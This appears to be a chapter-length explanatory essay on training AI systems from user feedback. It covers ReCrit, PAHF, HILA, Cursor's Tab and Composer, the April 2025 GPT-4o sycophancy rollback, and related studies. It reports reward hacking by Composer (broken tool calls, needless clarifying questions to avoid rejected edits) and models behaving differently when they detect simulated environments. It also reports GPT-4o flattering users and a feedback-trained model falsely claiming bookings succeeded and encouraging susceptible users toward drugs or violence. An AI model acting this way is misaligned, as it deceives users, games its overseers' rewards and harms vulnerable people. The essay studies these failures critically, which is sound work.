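The reward itself can also discourage giving in. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained models on science questions with feedback that might challenge, question or support an answer, regardless of whether it was right. The reward depended on both the first answer and the second:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
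| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Suppose that changing an answer always fixes it if it is wrong and spoils it if it is right. A model rewarded only for its final answer does best to change its first answer whenever the chance that it is right is below 50%. With ReCrit's rewards, the model does best to change it only if that chance is below 41%.

ReCrit raised average accuracy after feedback from 38.2% to 51.5% in one model and from 45.4% to 55.6% in a larger one. Some of this gain came from a separate model that decided the final answer before scoring, but rewarding only the final answer had brought little improvement. RL2F could do the same by having its teacher sometimes challenge a right answer and penalising the student for abandoning it. However, ReCrit's challenges were stock phrases, and a mistaken user may argue persuasively, which would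 be a harder test.

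## Asking before acting and being corrected afterwards: PAHF

A model trained with RL2F can use a correction for the rest of the conversation but loses it afterwards. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, an agent that can reuse corrections in later conversations because it keeps short written notes about each user. Its model's weights stay fixed. Users teach it by answering its questions before it acts and by correcting it afterwards.

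### From herbal tea to coffee

Avery, one of the paper's simulated users, asks a household robot for a favourite drink. The counter holds herbal tea, coffee and iced tea. The agent searches its notes on Avery for those closest in meaning to the request and the scene. It has no notes yet, so it asks which drink is Avery's favourite. Avery answers "herbal tea", and the agent picks it up.

The agent then updates its notes. A language model checks whether the answer contains personal information, which a "thank you" would not, and if so, condenses it into a short note. The program then looks up the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, the model merges them and the result replaces the old note. Otherwise, the program adds the new note to Avery's collection.

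At the next request, the agent finds the note and brings herbal tea without asking. Later, Avery comes to prefer coffee. The agent brings tea again, because the note seems to make asking unnecessary. Avery explains that coffee is now the favourite, and the agent rewrites the note and brings coffee from then on.

An agent that could only ask questions would keep bringing tea, because its note gives it no reason to ask. If it could instead learn only from corrections, it would have to start with a guess. In the paper's example, such an agent first brought coffee because many people like it, and learned that Avery wanted tea only when Avery complained.

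PAHF uses a hand-written prompt that instructs the model to ask when a request is unclear or depends on a preference missing from its notes. PAHF learns online, but it is not a meta-learner in the strict sense because no outer loop trained it to ask or to take notes.

### How many mistakes each kind of feedback prevents

Liang and colleagues also analyse the two kinds of feedback mathematically. A user makes T requests, and the agent makes a mistake whenever it does something other than what the user currently wants. The user's preferences change at most K times. A request is ambiguous if even the best guess from everything the agent knows would be wrong with at least some fixed probability. The share of requests that are ambiguous is γ. Before acting on an ambiguous request, the agent may ask up to k questions, each with m possible answers.

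Suppose that no request is ambiguous and Avery switches from tea to coffee once. An agent that ignores corrections cannot tell when the switch happens. If the switch is equally likely at any of 100 requests, the agent can do no better than bring tea for the first half and coffee for the second, and it makes 25 mistakes on average. Over T requests, the average is about T/4, so mistakes grow in proportion to the number of requests. An agent that rewrites its note at the first correction makes at most one mistake per change, or at most K mistakes over K changes.

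This result applies only to agents that never ask when their notes are unambiguous. An agent that checked with Avery at every tenth request would bring at most nine wrong drinks after a change in preference, even without corrections.

Now suppose that preferences stay the same but some requests are ambiguous. An agent that never asks gets a fixed share of the γT ambiguous requests wrong. A well-chosen question cuts the probability of a mistake to at most 1/m of its previous value, so k questions cut it to at most m^(−k). With both kinds of feedback, the expected number of mistakes is

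$$O\!\left(K+\gamma\,T\,m^{-k}\right)$$

Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, and changes preferences twice, and each question has three possible answers. An agent that guesses among three equally likely drinks gets about 133 of the ambiguous requests wrong. If it asks one question per ambiguous request, the proven upper bound on total mistakes is 2 + 200/3, or about 69. The bound falls to about 24 with two questions and about 9 with three. With seven it is just over 2, but the agent would then ask up to 1,400 questions to handle 1,000 requests. The bound does not account for the time the user spends answering. In the experiments, the agent could ask at most one question per task.

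The proof also assumes that users always answer truthfully and that one correction fixes everything until the next change. In the experiments, many preferences changed at once, and a correction about coffee contains no information about which shelf Avery now prefers.

### Four phases with simulated users

The household tests had 40 simulated users, whose preferences depended on the situation. For example, one user usually drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, played the users and ran the agent. In the shopping tests, 20 simulated users wanted products such as laptops. The agent chose one of three products or bought nothing. A product was right only if the user accepted all its listed features, and many wrong products had only one unacceptable feature.

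Each test had four phases. The agent first learned with feedback, then handled new requests without any. In the third phase, the users' preferences changed and the agent could learn from feedback again. For example, the user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. The fourth phase tested the agent on the new preferences, again without feedback. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly in the second and fourth phases.

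| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

(One passage of the paper gives 70.5% and 67.9% as household results after the change. The paper's own table and the project page for *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* both list them as results before it.)

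The agent that only asked questions did much worse after preferences changed. On household tasks, its success rate fell from 54.1% to 35.7%. It had stopped asking because it was confident in its notes from the first phase, even though it was now regularly wrong. An agent with no memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8% without learning anything, so the new preferences were apparently easier to guess. That makes the first agent's fall worse than it looks. Its success rate also fell with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, from 52.8% to 35.1%.

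In shopping, the same agent improved after the change, as did every other agent with a memory, which suggests the second set of preferences was easier to learn. That agent still finished 11 points behind the agent that only took corrections.

PAHF had the highest success rate in all four tests, but its lead over corrections alone was small. On household tasks after the change, PAHF scored 68.8% and corrections alone scored 68.3%, each with a reported error of more than one point. The test phases probably understate the value of questions, because corrections had already filled the notes by then. Questions help most when the agent first starts working with a user, and PAHF made the fewest total mistakes over the learning phases.

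The users were all simulated, and their corrections were unusually clear. Avery mentioned both the old favourite and the new one, and the shopping program named the feature that had ruled a product out. A real user might just say "not that" or fetch the coffee without saying anything, which would leave the agent with little or nothing to record.

### Changes that are harder to recognise

PAHF gives a clear new statement priority over an old note. An agent that weighs all past evidence equally can respond to corrections far too slowly. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested this with agents that chose among skills for simulated users and received feedback on each choice. Halfway through, every user got new, randomly drawn preferences. The simplest agent, which relied on past frequencies, ended with 17.9% accuracy, compared with 33.5% when preferences stayed the same. An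 agent that kept trying options it was unsure about adapted to the new preferences.

How the notes are organised also matters. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one simulated user whose tastes in food change over 20 tasks. An agent that kept a running summary and crossed out old tastes, such as spicy food, did better than one that searched the user's old records. The search often missed relevant records or returned outdated ones.

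But a program that rewrites a note at the first contrary remark can also go wrong. If Avery asks for coffee one morning, this may be a lasting change, an exception for early meetings or an order for a guest. Someone could also plant a false preference. *CAPTURE* (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark of 480 synthetic users. Some change their preferences abruptly, as PAHF's users do, while others change gradually over three to five events, switch back and forth, or want different things in different contexts. Among other options, the agent can ask the user for clarification or set the new information aside without updating its memory. Here a conflict between the notes and the user's latest remark prompts the question, so the agent can ask even when its notes record a clear preference.

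### Training the decision to ask

PAHF's rule for when to ask is fixed, but a model can also learn when a question is worthwhile. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question according to how much the user's reply helps:

$$\log\frac{p(y^*\mid x,u)}{p(y^*\mid x)}$$

Here x is the request, u is the user's reply, y* is the correct answer and p is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward for the question is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reply changes nothing, the reward is 0. Computing the reward requires a known correct answer. In training, a simulated user who knows what the request meant supplies the replies.

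*Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a group of language-model agents to decide when to ask an expert, then trains them on the expert's answers. In its system, HILA, three agents work on a problem for three rounds. In each round, an agent can endorse another agent's answer, write a new one or defer to the expert. A correct answer earns 1 point, minus a small penalty for writing a new answer and a larger one for deferring.

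Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points for writing a new answer and 0.3 for deferring to an expert who is right 95% of the time. Deferring then earns 0.65 points on average. Writing a new answer is better only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, and endorsing an existing answer is better only if that answer is more than 65% likely to be right. The penalties must be chosen carefully because an agent can also learn to ask too much from a badly designed reward, as happened with the coding assistant Composer.

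Reinforcement learning trains the agent to make this choice. Whenever an agent defers, the expert's full solution also becomes a training example, which may help the model solve similar problems itself. Yang and colleagues call these two kinds of training the inner and outer loop, but neither is an inner loop in the meta-learning sense, because neither adapts to a particular person. The table shows how they affect a small Llama 3 model's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

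| Training | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: deferred | MMLU: correct | MMLU: deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 29% | 68.3% | 19% |
| When to defer | 88.4% | 26% | 70.5% | 15% |
| When to defer, plus the expert's solutions | 89.9% | 17% | 73.6% | 5% |

The "human expert" was another language model, GPT-4o-mini. The best competing group of agents, which had no expert to ask, scored 84.9% on GSM8K, less than HILA scored before any training. So most of HILA's advantage on that benchmark came from access to a stronger model. The expert's solutions also had a lasting effect. After the full training, the small model working alone scored 82.1% on GSM8K, up from 72.8%, and 61.6% on MMLU, up from 58.0%. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from practice, because the training data included problems from the same collection.

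In both HILA and PAHF's household tests, agents asked fewer questions as they learned more. This was an improvement for HILA, because the answer to a school mathematics problem never changes. But a user's tastes can change, and the same decline caused the agent that relied on questions about Avery's tastes to fail. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it knows its user.

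Users also differ in how often they want to be asked, and an agent could record this preference too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on preferences about how an agent should assist its user. Those that retrieved individual memories did no better than no memory. They had sometimes stored the right preference but failed to retrieve it when needed. Memory kept in files worked better and tracked changes in preferences more closely, but the agent also applied preferences to situations they did not fit.

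### Notes or weights

HILA's expert teaches it things that are useful to everyone, so it makes sense to store them in shared weights. Avery's favourite drink is a lesson that applies only to Avery. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (September 2026) compared two ways of storing such personal lessons. They had 30 people complete 20 tasks each with an agent. Half of them, doctoral students in computer science, had it write abstracts for research papers. The other half, who had experience in data analysis, had it draw charts.

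One agent learned through notes on the user's preferences and working methods, which a separate language model updated after every session. A second agent learned through a small set of extra weights for each user. Training these weights made the agent more likely to produce the final version from each session and less likely to produce its own first attempt. Each person worked with one of these agents or with one that did not learn.

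The researchers scored each agent's first attempt at a task, made before its user had commented, against criteria drawn from that user's feedback in the session. The table shows the share of criteria met.

| Task | Stored in | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Notes | 81.7% | 85.4% |
| Abstracts | Weights | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| Charts | Notes | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| Charts | Weights | 69.0% | 81.1% |

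Each row covers only five people, so the small difference between notes and weights on charts means little. There is stronger evidence that the agents learned, because they improved more on criteria specific to one user than on those most users shared. With notes, for instance, abstracts improved by 6.2 points on personal criteria and 0.3 on shared ones. The agents found personal judgment harder to learn than formatting. They learned over 70% of what people taught them about the surface form of an abstract, but less than half of what people taught them about framing the problem.

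The people in this study could edit the agent's work directly as well as send messages. In a separate analysis of sessions with the agent that did not learn, notes based on messages alone would have raised the score on charts by 1.6 points, while notes based on everything people did, including their edits, would have raised it by 9.2. PAHF learns only from what users put into words, so it would miss much of this information.

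The agent that stored its lessons in weights read 63% less text on abstracts and 88% less on charts, because it had no notes to go through. Notes, however, are much easier for users to control. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that information stored in weights is hard to inspect, delete or update. Discarding one user's extra weights would remove everything the agent had learned from that person, but there is no simple way to remove a single preference. With notes, Avery could open the list, replace "herbal tea" with "coffee" and avoid the wrong drink. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) suggests letting users approve each note before the agent stores it.

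Asking an agent to forget something is much less reliable than deleting a note by hand. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems with 135 requests to forget, made during simulated conversations. To pass, a system had to forget the right information, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts and resist attempts to extract what it had supposedly forgotten. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests. Several had no way to delete anything and stored the request like any other remark.

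Replacing a fact worked better. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time, but the researchers could usually still extract the old one by probing for it. Xie and colleagues did not test PAHF, whose merged notes replace the old text. A merged note could still mention what Avery used to drink, though. In systems that keep the same information in several forms, deleting one copy also leaves the others in place.

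## Learning from users in production: Cursor's Composer and GPT-4o

PAHF's notes about Avery affect only Avery. A company can also train one shared model on the reactions of all its users, so that each person's reaction changes the answers everyone else gets. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains a coding agent this way several times a day. OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of ChatGPT's main model in April 2025 and withdrew the updated model within days.

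### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which happens more than 400 million times a day. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keep typing. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model could not predict what the programmer will do next, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

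Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe an older way to limit poor suggestions in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a separate model that apparently estimated the chance that a programmer would accept a suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab itself, using rewards that discourage poor suggestions.

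In their example, Tab should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so Tab should show it, but one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so Tab should not. For any other threshold c, the reward is 1 − c if the user accepts the suggestion and −c if they reject it. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

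C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that Cursor released the new Tab in September 2025. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the suggestions Tab stopped showing were mostly ones they would have rejected.

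### Why the data have to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy-gradient method, like COACH. If J is the average reward, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

On-policy data matter because the average is over actions that the current policy π_θ takes. Suppose the old model showed a poor suggestion in 80% of cases of a certain kind, and an update has cut this to 20%. In 100 new cases, the suggestion would appear 20 times, and the trainer would push its probability down each time. The old records contain 80 such examples per 100 cases, so training on them again would push the probability down four times as hard as it should. They also contain no examples of the mistakes the new model makes instead.

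Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can train the next one. For Tab, deploying a version and collecting its data took one and a half to two hours.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, a much larger model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a whole task. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments, which can imitate a programmer's computer well, but it is harder to simulate the programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a further training stage in which real users replace the simulated user.

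Cursor serves the current version of Composer, and the editor records how people respond to it. Software condenses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into rewards, which the trainer uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version for unexpected regressions, using its own CursorBench among other tests. If the version passes, Cursor deploys it and the cycle starts again. One cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Even then the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

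Federico Cassano, who led the Composer 2 research, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure, explain the limits of this stage in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, an agent can try the same task 16 or 128 times and the trainer can compare the attempts, as RL2F's training does, but a real user's request produces only one attempt. Keeping the data fully on-policy also leaves processors idle while they wait for people. Nobody gives feedback on a model too poor to use, so Composer has to be good before the live stage, which Dzhulgakov calls the cherry on top.

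Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how uncertain the figures are, or whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. If 80 of every 100 edits stayed in the code before, about 82 did afterwards under either interpretation.

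These improvements are small, but they would add up if each round brought another. Some of the drop in complaints may come from the shorter wait. The first two measures also seem close to what Composer's reward measures, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent check would be.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Training also exposed gaps in Composer's reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so these calls never led to a negative reward. Composer began to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail.

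Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Composer could learn to make broken calls even though those examples were discarded. Each failed attempt made another attempt less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, broken calls became more likely. Tab also earns 0 when it shows nothing, but its designers wanted the model to use that option. Cursor fixed Composer's problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

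The second gap was harder to recognise because it led Composer to ask clarifying questions, which users often welcome. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. If a kept edit scores 1 and a rejected one scores −1, an edit with a 45% chance of being kept has an expected score of −0.1, so asking a question, which scores 0, is the better choice. HILA gave its agents a fixed penalty for deferring to an expert. If Composer lost 0.2 for each question, making the edit would be the better choice.

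Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward kept encouraging it to ask even when requests were clear, and without intervention the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share, but they do not describe the new formula.

### Whether real users expose cheating

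Jackson and colleagues argue that models find it harder to get away with reward hacking in live training than in simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Some evidence supports this. Cassano reports that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they do not use in production. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes agents that searched a project's history and the web for finished solutions to test problems. When a user wants a new feature, there is usually no finished version for the agent to find.

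The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues themselves state. Both hacks arose because the reward failed to do this. A programmer who wanted an edit and got a needless question had reason to be annoyed, but the reward did not account for that. The engineers caught the problem by monitoring the editing rate, which was not part of the reward.

Users can expose a fault only if they notice it and it bothers them. An edit with a security hole may stay in the code for years and count as a success the whole time, and a polite reply can hide a failure. Users are least likely to expose a fault they like.

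### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into that problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company published two accounts of it, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29, 2025, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to reduce these effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

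The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's reinforcement learning already combined many rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

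A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

$$0.7(1-w)+0.5w-\big[0.5(1-w)+0.8w\big]=0.2-0.5w$$

Training rewards honesty more than flattery as long as w is below 0.4. Two changes that each raise w by 0.25 would pass if tested separately, but together they would raise it to 0.5, and training would then reward flattery more.

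OpenAI did not report testing the same update without the ratings, so its view of how much they contributed to the problem is a judgment, not a measurement. In its first account, the company said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it added that a user's stored memories can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they do so broadly. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

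### What the tests missed

OpenAI tested the update before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related topics. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

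The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward. If flattery raises the ratings used in training, it will probably raise them in the test too.

According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but others at the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The *Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the *Times* also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

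These cases do not show what the April update itself caused. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, describes a wave of strange emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Whatever led to those emails was already in the model before the April update.

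OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Neither account includes a promise to stop training on users' ratings.

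These safeguards would have little time to work at Cursor's pace. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to recognise the problem, and Cursor could deploy nine versions of Composer in that time. Programmers at least find out fairly quickly whether code runs, while someone who acts on bad personal advice may not see the result for months.

### Manipulating the susceptible few

Researchers had warned of this risk before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been safety-trained, and trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the latest version of the model talked with simulated users, so the data were on-policy. A language model rated the conversations, and training made the best-rated responses more likely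 and the worst-rated ones less likely.

The model learned from four kinds of conversation. In one, its booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" On political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views. With people unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. In therapy conversations, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

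Few real people would reward such a therapist, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why training leads there. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 50% of susceptible users, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users. The table shows the average approval when 2% of users are susceptible.

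| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.4% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

The third policy scores highest. A company that tracked only the average would see it rise by 0.8 points and might well release the model.

Standard tests were not much better at detecting the problem. Even models trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as before training. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. The tests OpenAI promised to add could therefore miss a model that flatters only a few people.

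Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful therapy advice but improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

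The researchers simulated every user and described the susceptible ones in ways that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the result held without such direct hints. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's judgments taught models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions, so at least one such effect also occurs with real people.

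### Where the flattery starts

Later work has disputed how much of a model's sycophancy comes from human approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training on three benchmarks. When the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase at any later stage was in OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

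These models learned from prepared sets of comparisons, not from the ratings of the people they were talking to. The study weakens the claim that preference training creates sycophancy, but it does not rule out that training on live ratings, which come from the person being flattered, could create it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain why the effect varies. It proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers. For example, if 30% of a model's answers flatter the user, training will produce more flattery when 50% of its high-reward answers flatter and less when only 20% do. The effect therefore depends on the model's earlier behavior, who rates its answers, and what those raters reward.

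### Learning from what users write

Users also tell a model what to change. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of all their messages, users tried again for a better answer and included some feedback, such as a request for more detail. They expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

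Their method, RLHI (Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction), turns these messages into comparisons. A model uses the user's message to rewrite its earlier answer, and training makes the rewrite more likely than the original. Each example includes a summary of the user's past conversations so that the model can learn what this kind of person prefers. For requests without a follow-up, a second version of the method generates 64 answers, and a reward model given the same summary picks the best and the worst.

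Jin and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama's answers won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. A model trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback won 46.3% of the time, so most of the gain did not depend on what users had written. Separately, ten people preferred RLHI's answers to the original Llama's about three times out of four.

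Users sometimes contradicted their earlier requests or asked for something harmful, so their raw feedback was of little use. Training on the unfiltered rewrites raised the score by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points after reward models had filtered out the poor ones. The result thus depends on how well the reward models filter as well as on the users.

RLHI has not yet been used to train a model on its own live conversations with users. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, RLHI kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama. A user who wrote "make it shorter" was complaining about ChatGPT's answer, but Llama's may already have been short. This mismatch would not arise if the model learned from its own conversations, as Composer does.

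Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used conversations from Jingyan, a shopping assistant that the Chinese retailer JD.com runs for its customers. Their system, LOFA, learns from purchases and from corrections. In the first stage, the agent ranks products for a customer who went on to buy something, and gets a higher reward the closer the purchased item is to the top. If the item is in position k among the first ten, the reward is

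$$\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third.

The second stage uses the customer's next message. A language model decides whether it criticises the answer, adds a requirement the agent could have inferred, rejects the products without a reason, or compares them. Two-thirds of the 8,249 examples were requirements of the inferable kind. The agent's own model then acts as a teacher. It reads the customer's next message along with the conversation and assigns new probabilities to each word of an answer that the student, which has not seen the message, has just written. The loss at each word is

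$$\sum_v p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where p_s(v) and p_t(v) are the probabilities the student and the teacher give to a possible next word v. Suppose the student has to choose between two products and gives 60% to one that arrives tomorrow. The teacher has read that the customer needs it today and gives that product 10%. The loss there is 0.75, while at words where the two agree it is 0. Training therefore changes mainly the parts of the answer that the complaint concerns.

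The table shows results on examples held out from training. The last column is a language model's judgment of whether the new answer addressed what the customer had said next.

| Training | Purchased item ranked first | Customer's point resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Corrections | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then corrections | 42.1% | 60.2% |

The agent used purchases to learn what people buy and corrections to learn to respond to what they ask. All testing used stored logs, so no customer saw the improved answers.

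Cursor used the same kind of training for Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026. When one tool call out of hundreds fails, the final reward hardly reflects it. The trainer therefore inserts a hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to give probabilities without the hint that are closer to those it gives with it. The correction here comes from the training process, not from a user.

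### When a correction is safer than approval

A user may give a thumbs-up because the answer was right, because it was pleasant or because it confirmed what they already believed. It is much harder for a model to score well in an unintended way when the feedback is a specific request, such as "I need it delivered today", because someone else can check whether the next answer meets it.

The advantage disappears if a company counts corrections instead of using their content. Composer's A/B tests treated fewer dissatisfied follow-ups as an improvement. The booking assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues would score well on that measure, because users don't complain about failures they can't see.

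Even a specific correction can teach a model to appear to comply without doing so. In one of LOFA's published examples, a customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day. The original answer promised same-day delivery but listed products marked as arriving the next day, including a NASA MARVEL jacket set and a PLAYBOY hoodie set. The trained agent again recommended products from both brands, but added that 30-minute delivery was available only for items sold by JD.com itself and advised the customer to prefer those marked as coming from the company's own warehouse. The judging model counted the problem as resolved. Zhang and colleagues give no delivery data for the recommended items. If these could not arrive that day, the training rewarded the agent for repeating the original mistake more convincingly.

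The user also has to know better than the model. Users are the best judges of whether they wanted a shorter answer or a different gift, but they can be wrong about medicine or arithmetic, and training on their objections then carries the same risk of sycophancy as RL2F. RLHI's filter rejects a rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, but that model also takes the user's preferences into account. For the mathematics part of their study, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to a step that people had already marked as wrong. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the study does not show what happens when the user points to a correct step.

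Some corrections accurately express what a person wants but still should not become training data. A susceptible user in the therapy conversations might write "stop lecturing me and support my decision", which clearly requests the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed. A check on whether the model followed the correction would approve the result. The check has to assess whether the new answer is good for the person, and neither a correction nor a thumbs-up can replace an independent judgment of that.

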